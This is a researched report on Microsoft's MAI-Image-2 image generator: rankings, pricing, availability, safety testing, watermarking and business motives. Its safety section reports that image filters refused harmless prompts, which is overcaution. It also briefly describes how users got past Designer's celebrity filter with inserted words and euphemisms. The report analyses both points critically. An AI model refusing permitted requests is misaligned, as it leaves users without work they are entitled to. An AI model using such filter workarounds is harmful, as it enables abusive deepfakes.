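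- For agreement with the prompt, a vision language model answers questions about what the image contains and adds points for correct details. In a separate check, it reasons through the image step by step and deducts points for errors.
- For attractiveness, the model grades the image by matching it against reference examples.
- For lettering, text-recognition software and a vision language model check the spelling and legibility of the words.

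A developer can use the separate scores to find out what to fix. If an image model loses votes on posters, the cause could be misspelled words or an ugly layout, and the votes don't show which. Most older benchmarks measure only some of these qualities. Of the 16 that Liang and colleagues compared with their own, four tested only lettering, and only three fully assessed attractiveness.

The weakness of these tests is the automatic judge. Liang and colleagues designed theirs to reduce the mistakes vision language models make with lettering, and they report that its scores agree strongly with human judgements. A fixed set of prompts also becomes less useful once developers train their models to do well on it, whereas Arena receives new prompts every day. Tencent makes image models of its own, so it has an interest in how benchmarks rank them.

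Arena voters' preferences don't show how often MAI-Image-2 misspelled words. A spelling score would have tested Microsoft AI's claim about readable text more directly, but the company didn't publish one.

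## Who could use the model, at what cost, and what did testers find?

The public in some countries could try MAI-Image-2 on MAI Playground from 19 March 2026, and developers could buy access through Microsoft Foundry from 2 April. A full-size picture cost developers about 3.5 cents. Microsoft added a cheaper, faster version, MAI-Image-2-Efficient, on 14 April. The news site Decrypt tested the original model and liked its photographs and lettering, but found the website restrictive. By early September, Microsoft had removed both versions from the list of image models in its instructions for developers.

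### From the Playground to Foundry

On launch day, anyone in a supported region could type prompts into MAI Playground. Microsoft AI also opened an API, which lets other companies' software request images automatically, but only to "select Microsoft customers" that needed images in large numbers. It named one, the advertising group WPP. Other businesses could apply for access.

Developers no longer needed an invitation once MAI-Image-2 was available in Foundry, where Microsoft's catalogue gives its release date as 2 April. They did need a paid account with Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, because Foundry's free tier allowed no requests to the model. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, Microsoft released two other in-house models at the same time, the speech-to-text model MAI-Transcribe-1 and the audio generator MAI-Voice-1.

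Microsoft labelled the Foundry version a preview. Previews come without a service-level agreement, a contractual promise about reliability, and Microsoft doesn't recommend them for products that customers depend on (Microsoft, 2026). A company could build an advertising tool on MAI-Image-2 in April, but Microsoft had not promised to keep the model running.

### Copilot, Bing and the European Union

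Microsoft doesn't appear to have announced when it finished rolling out the model to Copilot and Bing Image Creator. Microsoft AI wrote at launch that the model was "beginning to roll out" in both products, but Microsoft called the integration "planned" on a site for trying new AI projects. On 14 April, nearly four weeks after launch, VentureBeat reported that the Copilot integration was under way but not complete.

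That same day, Microsoft said that MAI-Image-2-Efficient was also rolling out across Copilot and Bing and would soon come to PowerPoint. From then on, a picture made with Microsoft's newest in-house generator could have come from either MAI-Image-2 or MAI-Image-2-Efficient. MAI-Image-2.5 was already live in PowerPoint when it was announced in June, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena*. Microsoft may have moved on to other models without completing the consumer rollout of MAI-Image-2.

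People in the European Union waited longer for the Playground, as they had for MAI-Image-1. Windows Central's *Microsoft’s latest AI image generator aims for accuracy over hype* noted at launch that only certain regions had access. In a footnote on 14 April, Microsoft said the Playground was open in "select markets including the US" and "coming soon to EU countries". The original model card has a field for a separate EU release date, but Microsoft AI gave only the Playground's date of 19 March, which could be misread as the date for Europe too.

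Businesses in the EU seem to have gained access through Foundry first. By May, Microsoft listed West Europe and Sweden Central among the six cloud regions where customers could set up the model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2e (Efficient) Model Card* (2026) puts "EU release coming soon" under the Playground's date but not under Foundry's. If Microsoft was selling the model to European customers by May, the "Coming soon" in its training data summary was out of date, and EU law probably already required it to publish that summary.

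The first clear EU date is for a later model, MAI-Image-2.5, for which Microsoft gives a release date of 2 June 2026 in the EU and elsewhere. That date doesn't show whether the Playground opened in the EU that day, or whether people there could ever try MAI-Image-2 on it.

### Limits of the website and limits of the model

Decrypt's reviewer ran into several restrictions, which VentureBeat summarised. Users had to wait 30 seconds between images and could make only 15 a day. Every image was square, and users couldn't upload one for the model to edit. A filter also blocked some harmless prompts.

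Most of these limits applied only to the website. Foundry lets developers choose an image's width and height, and limits requests per minute instead of per day, according to its documentation.

| | Website, as Decrypt found it | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 30-second wait between images | 9 to 90 requests a minute |
| Daily limit | 15 images | None listed |
| Shape | Square only | Square, tall or wide |
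| Changing an uploaded picture | Not possible | Not possible |

The website allowed 15 images a day with a 30-second wait between them, so using up the daily allowance took at least seven minutes. A developer on Foundry's lowest paid tier, at nine images a minute, could request 15 in under two minutes and then keep requesting more. At that rate, 10,000 images would take about 18.5 hours. At 90 a minute, they would take less than two hours. The tier depends on the customer's subscription, and customers can apply for a higher quota.

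Image shape matters in practical work because slides and phone screens are rarely square. Ganguly's *Generate Images with MAI-Image-2 and MAI-Image-2e* includes a sample program for Foundry developers that suggests four sizes, one of them 1365 by 768 pixels. That size is almost exactly 16:9, the shape of a television screen, and is as wide as Foundry allows. A designer who wants a long banner for the top of a website has to crop an image or extend it with another tool.

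The model itself could not edit images because it accepts only text. To change one price on a poster, a user had to alter the prompt and generate the whole poster again, which could also change everything else in the picture. Microsoft lists English, the language of the model's training text, as the only supported language, although some prompts in other languages may still work.

Newer models did not always have higher request limits. In June, Foundry allowed only 2 to 12 requests a minute for MAI-Image-2.5. Generating 10,000 images on the lowest paid tier would have taken about three and a half days, which gave customers with large orders a reason to stay with the older model.

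### The cost of one image and of 10,000

Microsoft charges for MAI-Image-2 by the token. A text token covers about four characters of the prompt. Microsoft bills images in image tokens, and Ganguly writes that their number depends on the size of the image. VentureBeat gives the original prices as $5 per million text tokens and $33 per million image tokens.

Ganguly's program assumes about 1,056 tokens for an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels and 75 tokens for a typical prompt of 300 characters. The cost in dollars is then

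(75 × 5 + 1,056 × 33) / 1,000,000 = 0.0352

or about 3.5 cents. The prompt accounts for only 1% of this. It would have to be almost 7,000 tokens long, more than 20 full pages of this kind of text at 300 tokens each, before it cost as much as the picture.

| | MAI-Image-2 | MAI-Image-2-Efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million text tokens | $5 | $5 |
| Price per million image tokens | $33 | $19.50 |
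| One image with a 75-token prompt | 3.5 cents | 2.1 cents |
| 10,000 images | $352 | $210 |

The least certain part of this estimate is the number of tokens per image. Ganguly calls 1,056 approximate and refers readers to Azure's price list for an exact figure. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2e*, the catalogue entry for the efficient version, gives a limit of 4,096 output tokens. If a full-size picture used that many, it would cost about 8 cents on the efficient version instead of 2.1, and 10,000 pictures would cost about $800. A developer planning a large order could find the actual cost per image by generating a few and checking the bill.

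Users also pay for the images they discard. A designer who keeps one image in five pays about 18 cents for each image kept. A model with a higher price per image could therefore cost less overall if it follows prompts more reliably.

Prices per token are a poor basis for comparing models because models can use different numbers of tokens per image. Microsoft sells OpenAI's GPT Image 2 on Foundry for $30 per million image tokens, slightly less than its original price for MAI-Image-2. But at $30 per million, a model that uses 2,000 tokens per image would cost 6 cents an image, more than the 3.5 cents estimated for MAI-Image-2. Microsoft charged $47 per million for MAI-Image-2.5, 42% more than the original price of MAI-Image-2, but the price per image rose by the same percentage only if both models count tokens in the same way.

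### MAI-Image-2-Efficient

Microsoft released MAI-Image-2-Efficient, also called MAI-Image-2e, less than two weeks after MAI-Image-2 reached Foundry. The announcement was headed "Flagship Quality, 41% Lower Cost". The image price was 41% lower, at $19.50 instead of $33, but the text price was the same.

Microsoft also said the new version was 22% faster and "4x more efficient". According to the footnote, Microsoft based the efficiency figure on how many 1024 by 1024 pixel images each Nvidia H100 chip could produce in a given time. The figure does not mean that images cost a quarter as much. Microsoft gave both models the same target for how long a user waits, and chose the number of images processed together to suit each model.

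Suppose both models have to return a picture within ten seconds. If a chip can finish two MAI-Image-2 pictures in that time, it can finish eight from the efficient version. Each user still waits ten seconds, but Microsoft needs only a quarter as many chips to serve the same number of people. If several chips normally share the work on one picture, the gain could instead come from using fewer chips per picture.

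Ganguly's program wrongly converts the fourfold efficiency gain into a 75% cut in the price of image output, and so calculates that 10,000 pictures from the efficient version would cost about $91. At Microsoft's actual price, they would cost about $210, so a company that budgeted with the program would have enough money for less than half of its pictures.

The gap between the two percentages suggests that Microsoft kept much of the saving. A chip that produces four times as many images, each sold at 59% of the old price, brings in about 2.4 times as much revenue if customers order enough images to keep it busy. Microsoft has other costs, so its profit may not have risen by the same factor.

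The speed claim, "22% faster", is less precise. It could mean that a ten-second picture now takes 7.8 seconds, or that the model works at 1.22 times the old speed and takes 8.2. The documentation qualifies the figure with "up to", but the announcement doesn't. Ganguly's program lets developers time both models on the same prompt, for a product shot of a smartphone on a white background, but includes a warning that one measurement isn't a benchmark.

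Microsoft has not disclosed how it made MAI-Image-2e more efficient. In the model card, it says only that the model is based on MAI-Image-2, and gives the same training dates for both. VentureBeat suggested that it was a distilled model. But cutting the number of steps from 40 to four, as in Qwen's distilled version, would normally shorten the wait by much more than 22%. Microsoft may have cut fewer steps, used another method, or used the reduced computation to generate each picture on less hardware.

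#### Faster than which competitors?

The announcement also claimed that MAI-Image-2-Efficient was "40% faster on average than other leading text-to-image models". The footnote lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash with a high level of reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Gemini 3 Pro Image for this comparison. Microsoft also timed OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 at its high setting, but the footnote doesn't make clear whether the 40% average includes it.

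Microsoft accessed Google's models through Google's AI Studio and its own through Foundry, so the times it measured reflect the two companies' networks and servers as well as their models. It compared median times, which half of all requests beat. As VentureBeat pointed out, a median doesn't show how long the slowest requests take, and those may matter most to a customer whose users are waiting for a picture in a chat.

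Comparing MAI-Image-2-Efficient with its competitors' average time can also make its lead over the fastest one look larger than it is. If Microsoft's model took six seconds and three competitors took seven, eight and fifteen, it would need 40% less time than their ten-second average but only 14% less than the fastest. Such an effect is plausible because the comparison included a model set to reason at length before drawing. Microsoft published a chart of the times, but not the prompts or the number of requests behind it.

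The comparison also left out smaller developers, including Black Forest Labs, whose FLUX.2 models Microsoft sells through Foundry. The speed of those models would have been relevant to customers choosing between models there. Google's two image models and GPT Image 1.5 had also outranked the original MAI-Image-2 on Arena, so the claim supports choosing the efficient version for its speed but not for its image quality.

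#### Which version for which job?

Microsoft recommended the efficient version for large numbers of product shots, advertisements and app mock-ups, and for short text such as headlines. It recommended the original for portraits, photorealistic scenes and longer text. The efficient version would save a shop about $142 on 10,000 similar pictures of shoes, but a magazine that needs one cover would have little reason to accept a worse picture to save less than two cents.

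Microsoft gave contradictory advice about which version to use for illustration. Its announcement recommended the original model for "stylized looks like anime or illustration". In *Introducing MAI-Image-2-Efficient*, posted the same day on Microsoft's blog for Foundry developers, Moneypenny (2026) called the efficient version a strong choice for illustration and animation because of its sharp, well-defined lines. She said the original's smoother, subtler contrast suited photographs.

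Microsoft didn't publish evidence that the efficient version matched the original's quality. The efficient version's model card refers readers to the MAI-Image-2 card for performance and safety, but the scores there are for the original model's images. Microsoft promised "flagship quality" in its announcement, while Ganguly describes "a slight quality trade-off". VentureBeat noted that Microsoft had not addressed whether the loss would be visible on complex prompts.

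The release's status was also confusing. Microsoft wrote "No waitlist, no preview" in the announcement, but Moneypenny and the model card described the Foundry version as a public preview. In June, the catalogue marked the efficient version as generally available, while the documentation still called it a preview. The status matters to businesses because it indicates whether Microsoft considered the model ready for the production work it was advertising.

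### What testers found

Decrypt's review is the main hands-on account of the original model. According to VentureBeat's summary, the reviewer called photorealism "a real strength" and lettering "a legitimate highlight", saying the model "handled complex typography with far more consistency than we expected". In some comparisons, the model beat OpenAI's GPT-Image on image quality and text, although GPT-Image ranked higher on Arena.

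The praise for photographs fits the model's category rankings on Arena. The praise for lettering seems less consistent with its eighth place there for text rendering, but Arena compared the model with its competitors, while Decrypt's reviewer judged it partly against low expectations, which were reasonable after MAI-Image-1.

A win over OpenAI's model in a short test isn't surprising either. Based on Arena's launch scores, voters would prefer MAI-Image-2's picture to GPT Image 1.5's in 42% of comparisons. With that chance on each of five prompts, MAI-Image-2 would win at least three about 35% of the time. A review is more useful for learning how a model fails and how pleasant it is to use.

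Windows Central judged the model "not top-tier just yet" based on its Arena ranking. The article doesn't report any images its writer made with the model, so the verdict adds little evidence about quality. The writer found it "a bit funny" that Microsoft promoted a ranking in which Google and OpenAI were ahead of it. He also wrote that the model seemed capable of creating realistic images.

Microsoft quoted one outside tester of the efficient version, Vanessa Salvo, a product manager at the picture agency Shutterstock. She said it showed "strong progress in prompt fidelity" and was "trending in the right direction". This is mild praise for a model that Microsoft called production-ready, especially in a quotation Microsoft chose itself. Shutterstock was testing the model as a partner rather than as an independent reviewer, and the announcement included none of Shutterstock's results.

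Ganguly's program includes advice that suggests where users had trouble. It recommends that developers put the exact words they want in quotation marks, and lists missing quotation marks as the likely cause of garbled text. Its sample prompts include one for a conference banner with the words "Microsoft Foundry 2026" in large bold letters and one for three icons labeled "Transcribe", "Voice" and "Image". It attributes pictures that look like generic stock photographs to vague prompts, and recommends adding the subject, style, lighting, camera and composition. Some failures may therefore have been avoidable, although a user who follows the advice can still get a misspelled word.

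### Is MAI-Image-2 still available?

Microsoft has probably stopped offering MAI-Image-2 to new Foundry customers, though the evidence is mixed. In mid-June, the documentation still listed MAI-Image-2 and its efficient version alongside two MAI-Image-2.5 models. By 4 September, it listed only five models, all from the 2.5 and 2.6 families. If Microsoft withdrew MAI-Image-2 when it changed the list, the model was on general sale for at most five months.

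Microsoft's *Foundry Models定價*, the Taiwanese edition of its price list, still listed both versions in late November. But it omitted MAI-Image-2.6, which had been in the documentation since at least early September. Microsoft was evidently not keeping the list up to date, so the documentation is the better guide.

Neither source establishes what happened to customers already using the model. Microsoft publishes a schedule of retirement dates so that developers can plan to switch models. In June, the schedule listed dates for OpenAI's image models on Foundry, such as 16 December 2026 for GPT Image 1.5, but did not include MAI-Image-2.

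Microsoft AI announced a newer model, MAI Image 2.7, on 17 November in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026). The image link in the division's website menu now leads to that model.

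## How did Microsoft try to prevent harmful images?

Microsoft filtered harmful pictures out of MAI-Image-2's training data and used classifiers, programs that sort content into categories, to block harmful images in its products. Before release, an in-house team tried repeatedly to get past these safeguards. Microsoft AI reported that the number of weaknesses fell significantly over several rounds of fixes. It published no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how often harmful images got through. Reviewers found that the filters sometimes blocked harmless requests.

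### The listed risks and earlier complaints

In the model card, Microsoft AI lists four common risks of image generators: violence and gore, sexual content and nudity, depictions of public figures, and copies of trademarked or otherwise protected material. Its stated aim was narrower, to reduce "harmful or inappropriate (e.g., violent, gory, sexual) images", and it names only those kinds of content when describing its safety testing. A convincing fake photograph of a senator taking a bribe could do more damage than a gory or sexual image.

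When Microsoft AI announced MAI-Image-2.5, it acknowledged that image models can also reproduce biases in their training data and draw details that look plausible but are wrong. It advised people to review images before using them in sensitive work such as news, law or medicine.

Microsoft had already faced public complaints about its image tools in 2024, when they ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. That January, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X. The news site 404 Media linked them to a Telegram group where people used Microsoft's Designer. Members got around the tool's block on celebrities' names by inserting an extra word, and described sexual scenes without using sexual terms. Microsoft then tightened Designer's filters.

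In March 2024, Microsoft engineer Shane Jones wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board about the company's image generator, then called Copilot Designer. He had found that the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced a sexualised picture of a woman. He had urged Microsoft for three months to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, but Microsoft kept it online. Within days of his letter, CNBC found that Microsoft had blocked some of the prompts he had complained about, such as "pro choice", but that "car accident" still produced bloody scenes.

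In the Swift case, users disguised their requests, while in Jones's case the model produced harmful content from an innocent prompt. Blocking a phrase does little about either problem, because users can reword their requests and the model may produce harmful content from other innocent prompts.

### What each layer can catch

Microsoft's first protection was to filter the training data. Microsoft says it used safety classifiers to remove sensitive images, applied Bing's safety filters to pictures from the web, and excluded crawled content that broke its responsible AI rules. A model trained on few pictures of wounds will probably draw them badly however the prompt is worded, so this filtering still helps when later checks fail.

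But filters miss some images, and MAI-Image-2 had more than a billion training images. If one in 1,000 of a billion images were harmful and the classifiers caught 99% of those, 10,000 would remain. Filtering also can't remove every harmless subject that could be part of a harmful picture. For example, a model that can draw a person lying on a pavement and a puddle of red paint may be able to combine them into something that looks like a murder scene.

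Microsoft describes the people it wanted in the data as "unidentified". If it left names out of the captions, the model would have had less chance to learn what a particular politician looks like. But Wikipedia and alt text often name the people in pictures, so some names may have remained.

The other checks run in the product. For MAI-Image-2, Microsoft AI mentions "content classifiers" without explaining what they examine. Microsoft is more specific about version 2.5, which has filters for both prompts and finished images.

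A prompt filter can stop an openly harmful request before the model uses any computing power on it. It can miss misspellings and euphemisms, and it would probably allow "car accident", though the resulting picture could be gory. An output filter examines the picture itself, so it can catch nudity or gore even if the prompt was innocent. It is less useful when the harm depends on context, because the same realistic picture of a flooded street could illustrate a novel or spread a false report of a disaster.

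An output filter is also vulnerable to repeated attempts, because the model starts from new noise each time and may produce a different picture for the same prompt. If the filter misses one in 20 harmful pictures, a user who makes 15 attempts (the daily limit Decrypt found on MAI Playground) has a 54% chance of getting at least one past it. Monitoring users' accounts for repeated misuse can help. Microsoft says in *MAI Image 2.5 (Private Preview)*, its notes for developers testing that version, that abuse monitoring and content filtering stay on.

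OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives figures on how well two filters can work together. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images, used an automated grader to identify the pictures that broke its rules, and measured how many of those each filter would have stopped. It tested the model in standard mode and in "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons about a request before drawing.

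| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Share the prompt filter caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share the image filter caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share at least one filter caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Images both filters missed | 27 | 58 |

If the filters' mistakes were unrelated, about 20 pictures would have got past both in standard mode and 56 in thinking mode. The actual numbers were only slightly higher. Two imperfect filters can do much better than one when they mostly make different mistakes. The filters caught a smaller share of forbidden pictures in thinking mode, but the model also produced far fewer of them, so in each mode fewer than 1% of all images were harmful and went undetected. Microsoft has not published the figures needed to compare its filters with OpenAI's.

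### How Microsoft tested the safeguards

Microsoft used red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system produce harmful output. According to Microsoft AI, the company's AI Red Team imitated attackers ranging from people who simply ask for a forbidden picture to people who use advanced techniques. The team developed attacks in eight categories of harm and brought in subject-matter experts to evaluate the model. Microsoft AI did not name the categories or say whether the experts came from outside the company.

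The team tested the model before and after Microsoft added safeguards. When the team found a weakness, the developers tried to fix it, and the team then tested the updated model. Microsoft AI says the number of findings "decreased significantly" after several rounds, and the remaining ones generally took "moderate to high levels of adversarial effort to reproduce".

A fall in findings is weak evidence by itself, because developers were fixing the problems the team had reported. Without numbers, readers also can't tell whether findings fell from 400 to 100 or from 8 to 2. A better test would use attacks the developers hadn't seen and report how many succeeded.

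The result about effort is more useful because it suggests that someone who simply asked for a forbidden picture would usually fail. But Microsoft AI did not define "moderate", and "generally" means that some attacks may have been easy. An attack that takes an expert days to find can also become easy once the expert posts the wording online, as the Telegram group's tricks showed.

Microsoft AI also described its results in specific content areas as "similar to comparable image generation models", but it named no competitors and gave no scores, so the claim doesn't show how safe MAI-Image-2 was. In May 2026, the model's entry in Microsoft's developer catalogue still had blank fields for safety evaluations and known limitations.

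OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) disclosed much more than Microsoft did, giving results for nine categories. With GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, the prompts designed to produce forbidden images that succeeded despite the safeguards were 0.52% for sexual content, 0.64% for violence, 0.35% for political content and 2.86% for wrongdoing. These aren't independent measurements, because OpenAI wrote the prompts and used an automated grader that can make mistakes. They still show where OpenAI's safeguards were weakest, which Microsoft's account does not.

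### Less detail for newer models

Microsoft published even less about the safety of later versions:

- For MAI-Image-2.5, Microsoft described the same kind of red teaming but replaced "eight harm categories" with "multiple harm categories". It left out the statement that findings had fallen.
- Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.5-Pro Model Card* (2026), from July, repeats that account without adding results.
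- For MAI-Image-2.6, Microsoft reported that safety was "broadly consistent with the prior model version". It had published no safety results for the prior version, so readers have nothing to compare this with.

The later models also posed a new risk because version 2.5 could edit uploaded photographs, including those of real people, while MAI-Image-2 accepted only text. Microsoft added a list of unacceptable uses to the cards, such as impersonating real individuals, but the list doesn't show how often the filters stop them.

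How well the filters work now matters under EU law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) introduced a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers other systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. The law's preamble lists data cleaning, prompt guardrails and content filters as examples of safeguards, and describes adequate ones as those that "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images.

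Microsoft uses these kinds of safeguards, but it has not published evidence that they work well enough to meet that standard. The law doesn't require the company to publish failure rates, and it may have better evidence it could give regulators.

### When the filters refuse harmless requests

Filters that block more harmful requests usually block more harmless ones too. Decrypt's reviewer asked MAI-Image-2 for a cartoon of a spider chasing a woman and got a refusal. A prompt filter might have classified the prompt as violence against a woman, although a person would recognise the scene as comic. The reviewer couldn't tell which check had blocked the request.

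A blogger had similar trouble with Microsoft's tools in April, according to freshbrewed.science's *Microsoft AI Image Gen* (2026). Copilot twice rejected a request as unsafe but accepted it when the blogger chose the "Think Deeper" setting. MAI Playground timed out and refused a request, then produced the picture on a later attempt. The MAI Playground failure may have been a technical fault rather than a safety decision, and Copilot may have been using a different image model.

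Even an accurate filter can block many more harmless prompts than harmful ones, because most prompts are harmless. Suppose that 1,000 of every million prompts are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would block 950 harmful prompts and 9,990 harmless ones, so about nine in ten blocks would be mistakes. A stricter filter that caught 99% of the harmful prompts but blocked 5% of the rest would block 40 more harmful prompts and about 40,000 more harmless ones.

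Whether the stricter filter is worth it depends on the harm it prevents. Many people would accept 1,000 refused cartoons to prevent one image of child abuse, but not to prevent one picture of a bloody nose. A company can therefore set a stricter threshold for some categories than for others. Microsoft has not disclosed its thresholds.

Microsoft's later models have also refused harmless requests. Nate's Image Model Arena's *MAI-Image 2.5 contact sheet*, a reviewer's test unrelated to the Arena leaderboard, reports that Microsoft's filters blocked 10 of 40 prompts. The blocked prompts included a 1950s school dance, a 1980s roller disco and advertisements showing people eating burgers. Rewording the dance and disco prompts got them through. Two fashion prompts passed only when the reviewer replaced the person with a mannequin, which suggests that the filters were especially strict about pictures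 of people.

This was a small test by one person, and several of the prompts were similar, so 25% is not a reliable estimate of how often ordinary users had requests refused. One of the prompts asked for a "pinup centerfold", which a filter could reasonably flag. But a photographer or advertiser who works mainly with people could find such a filter a serious obstacle.

Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI published a false refusal rate in these safety documents. That rate also matters for judging safety results, because a company could report very few harmful images if its model refused almost every request.

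### Do the images carry a mark?

Microsoft hasn't confirmed whether every image from MAI-Image-2 carries a mark showing that AI made it. The model cards for versions 2, 2.5 and 2.6 don't mention watermarks or provenance data, which records where a file came from. Whether an image carries a mark probably depends on where the user made it.

Images from Bing Image Creator probably have provenance data. MediaPost's *Microsoft Bing Integrates Content Credentials For AI-Generated Images* reported that Microsoft had introduced Content Credentials and an invisible watermark for all of the tool's images. Content Credentials are digitally signed information attached to a file, including when it was created. If someone changes the picture, the signature no longer matches. Microsoft adopted them before it had its own image models, but a policy for all images should cover MAI-Image-2's too.

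Microsoft says its office software adds information about AI use to an image's metadata even if visible watermarks are off. This information can include the names of the model and the app.

It is less clear whether MAI images generated in Foundry include Content Credentials. Microsoft says that all images from OpenAI's models in Foundry do, but it makes no such promise in its instructions for the MAI image models. It tells developers to disclose that images are AI-generated when they publish them, and to add safety measures suited to their own products.

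Metadata, the information attached to an image, is easy to lose because screenshots don't copy it and some websites remove it from uploads. An invisible watermark changes the pixels slightly, so it can survive copying, but people need the right software to detect it. Tom's Hardware reported that a developer had found an invisible watermark in images from Microsoft's Paint and Photos apps, which return an error if they can't add the mark. Those images came from Stable Diffusion, another image generator, so this isn't evidence that MAI-Image-2's images have the same watermark.

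EU law has required such marks since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) explains that providers of AI systems must mark generated images in a form that software can read. People and organisations that publish deepfakes must also label them clearly for viewers. The European Parliament and Council gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule for systems that were on the market before August.

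Microsoft has signed the part of the code meant for providers, according to a list the European Commission (2026) updated in November. The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the law. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that signatories commit to several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata. Microsoft has therefore committed to marking images from its own products, but its signature does not prove that every older MAI-Image-2 image is marked.

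The legal duty to mark images falls on whoever provides the AI system, not on the developer of the underlying model. A company that built its own advertising tool on MAI-Image-2 could therefore be responsible for marking the images. It would need to know whether the files it received from Foundry were already marked, but Microsoft didn't state this in its instructions for the model.

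## Why did Microsoft build its own image model, and what followed it?

Microsoft built its own image models mainly to cut the cost of generating images in its products and to rely less on OpenAI. MAI-Image-2 replaced little of what OpenAI supplied, but its successor, MAI-Image-2.5, became the default in Bing Image Creator in July 2026 and took over image tasks in PowerPoint and OneDrive. OpenAI's models still powered image features in Microsoft 365 Copilot in May 2026, and Microsoft has the right to use them until 2032.

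### The contract with OpenAI

Goldman and Kahn reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (2025) that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had barred it from doing its own research into artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The contract also limited the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model. Suleyman, who joined the company in March 2024, called this "a big limitation" for a business of Microsoft's size.

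The two companies lifted the ban on 28 October 2025. According to a joint statement published by Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI (2025), Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. A computing limit remained only for AGI work that used OpenAI's intellectual property, and it was far above what developers then used to train leading models. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. It also held about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion.

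Microsoft announced MAI-Image-1 15 days before the new agreement, so the old contract did not stop it from making image generators. The agreement may still have helped MAI-Image-2, which began training the following January. A company free to build the most advanced models has more reason to buy chips and hire researchers, and an image team can benefit from both.

The companies revised their agreement again on 27 April 2026, about five weeks after MAI-Image-2's launch. Microsoft (2026) listed the main changes:

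- Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud company.
- Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue.
- OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models in exchange for no longer paying a share of revenue on the OpenAI products it resells. OpenAI's models became more profitable for Microsoft to resell, but cloud rivals such as Amazon could now offer them too. This gave Microsoft a new reason to have good models of its own, although it came too late to explain why Microsoft built MAI-Image-2.

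### The Superintelligence team

*Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) announced the team behind MAI-Image-2 on 6 November 2025, nine days after the October agreement. Suleyman defined superintelligence as AI that far exceeds human performance at all tasks. The "humanist" kind would stay under human control and concentrate on particular problems. His examples were AI companions, medical diagnosis and clean energy, and he didn't mention image generation.

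An image generator was therefore an odd early product for a team with that name. But Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft would need several years to be fully on the path to the most advanced AI. An image model could be useful in Bing and PowerPoint much sooner.

In March 2026, Microsoft reorganised its AI work so that Suleyman could concentrate on models. Reuters' *Microsoft rejigs Copilot teams, freeing up AI chief for superintelligence push* (2026) dates the announcement to 17 March, two days before MAI-Image-2's release. Microsoft combined its consumer and business versions of Copilot under Jacob Andreou, who had led product and growth at Microsoft AI. *Announcing Copilot leadership update* contains messages to staff from Suleyman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Nadella wrote that Suleyman would continue to lead the superintelligence work, and Suleyman wrote that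 he could now give it "all my energy".

He still had some involvement in Microsoft's products. He joined a new Copilot leadership team, and Andreou kept a secondary reporting line to him. The reorganisation may help explain how quickly new versions of MAI-Image-2 followed, but not why Microsoft built the model, which was finished or nearly finished by then.

### Cost, control and independence

Microsoft has been most explicit about cost. Nadella and Suleyman both mentioned lowering "COGS" (cost of goods sold), here the cost of providing AI services to customers. Suleyman wrote that these savings were necessary to run AI at the "immense scale" Microsoft expected.

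In July, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Image-2.5-Pro and MAI-Voice-2-Flash* (2026) reported that MAI-Image-2.5 cut the cost of graphics chips (GPUs) in PowerPoint by up to 84% compared with OpenAI's GPT Image 2. Suleyman put the reduction at about 85% in The Star's *Microsoft is replacing OpenAI image models in PowerPoint, Bing* (2026), a Bloomberg report, but the announcement's "up to" makes 84% the best case rather than a typical one.

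Microsoft can save this much even though, according to The Star, it currently gets OpenAI's models free. It still has to provide the computers that run them, so a model that needs less computing costs less to use.

Microsoft also has to pay to develop its own models, so whether it saves money overall depends on how many pictures people make. If development costs D, each picture costs c with OpenAI's model, and the in-house model saves a fraction s of that, the number of pictures needed to recover the cost is

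N = D / (s × c)

If an image made with OpenAI's model cost 5 cents in computing and Microsoft's own model cut that by 84%, Microsoft would save 4.2 cents per image. It would then need to make about 2.4 billion images to recover a hypothetical development cost of $100 million. Few companies could expect to make that many, but Microsoft can offer a model to the users of Bing and Office. It has not disclosed what its image models cost to develop.

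Suleyman also called the in-house technology "higher quality", according to The Next Web's *Microsoft is rewiring itself for the AI era, on offence and defence*. Arena's ranking doesn't support this for text-to-image generation. Its June scores imply that voters would prefer MAI-Image-2.5's picture to GPT Image 2's in only 32% of comparisons. Microsoft's model may do better on slides or at editing, but the company published no comparison of quality in PowerPoint.

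Microsoft also gives control over its products as a motive. Microsoft AI wrote that developing its own models lets it fit them to the people who use Microsoft's products. As evidence, it pointed to OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, where MAI-Image-2.5 edits photos. The company said that with the new model, people saved their edits at a 26% higher rate, and the 95th-percentile waiting time, which one request in 20 exceeds, fell by about 25%.

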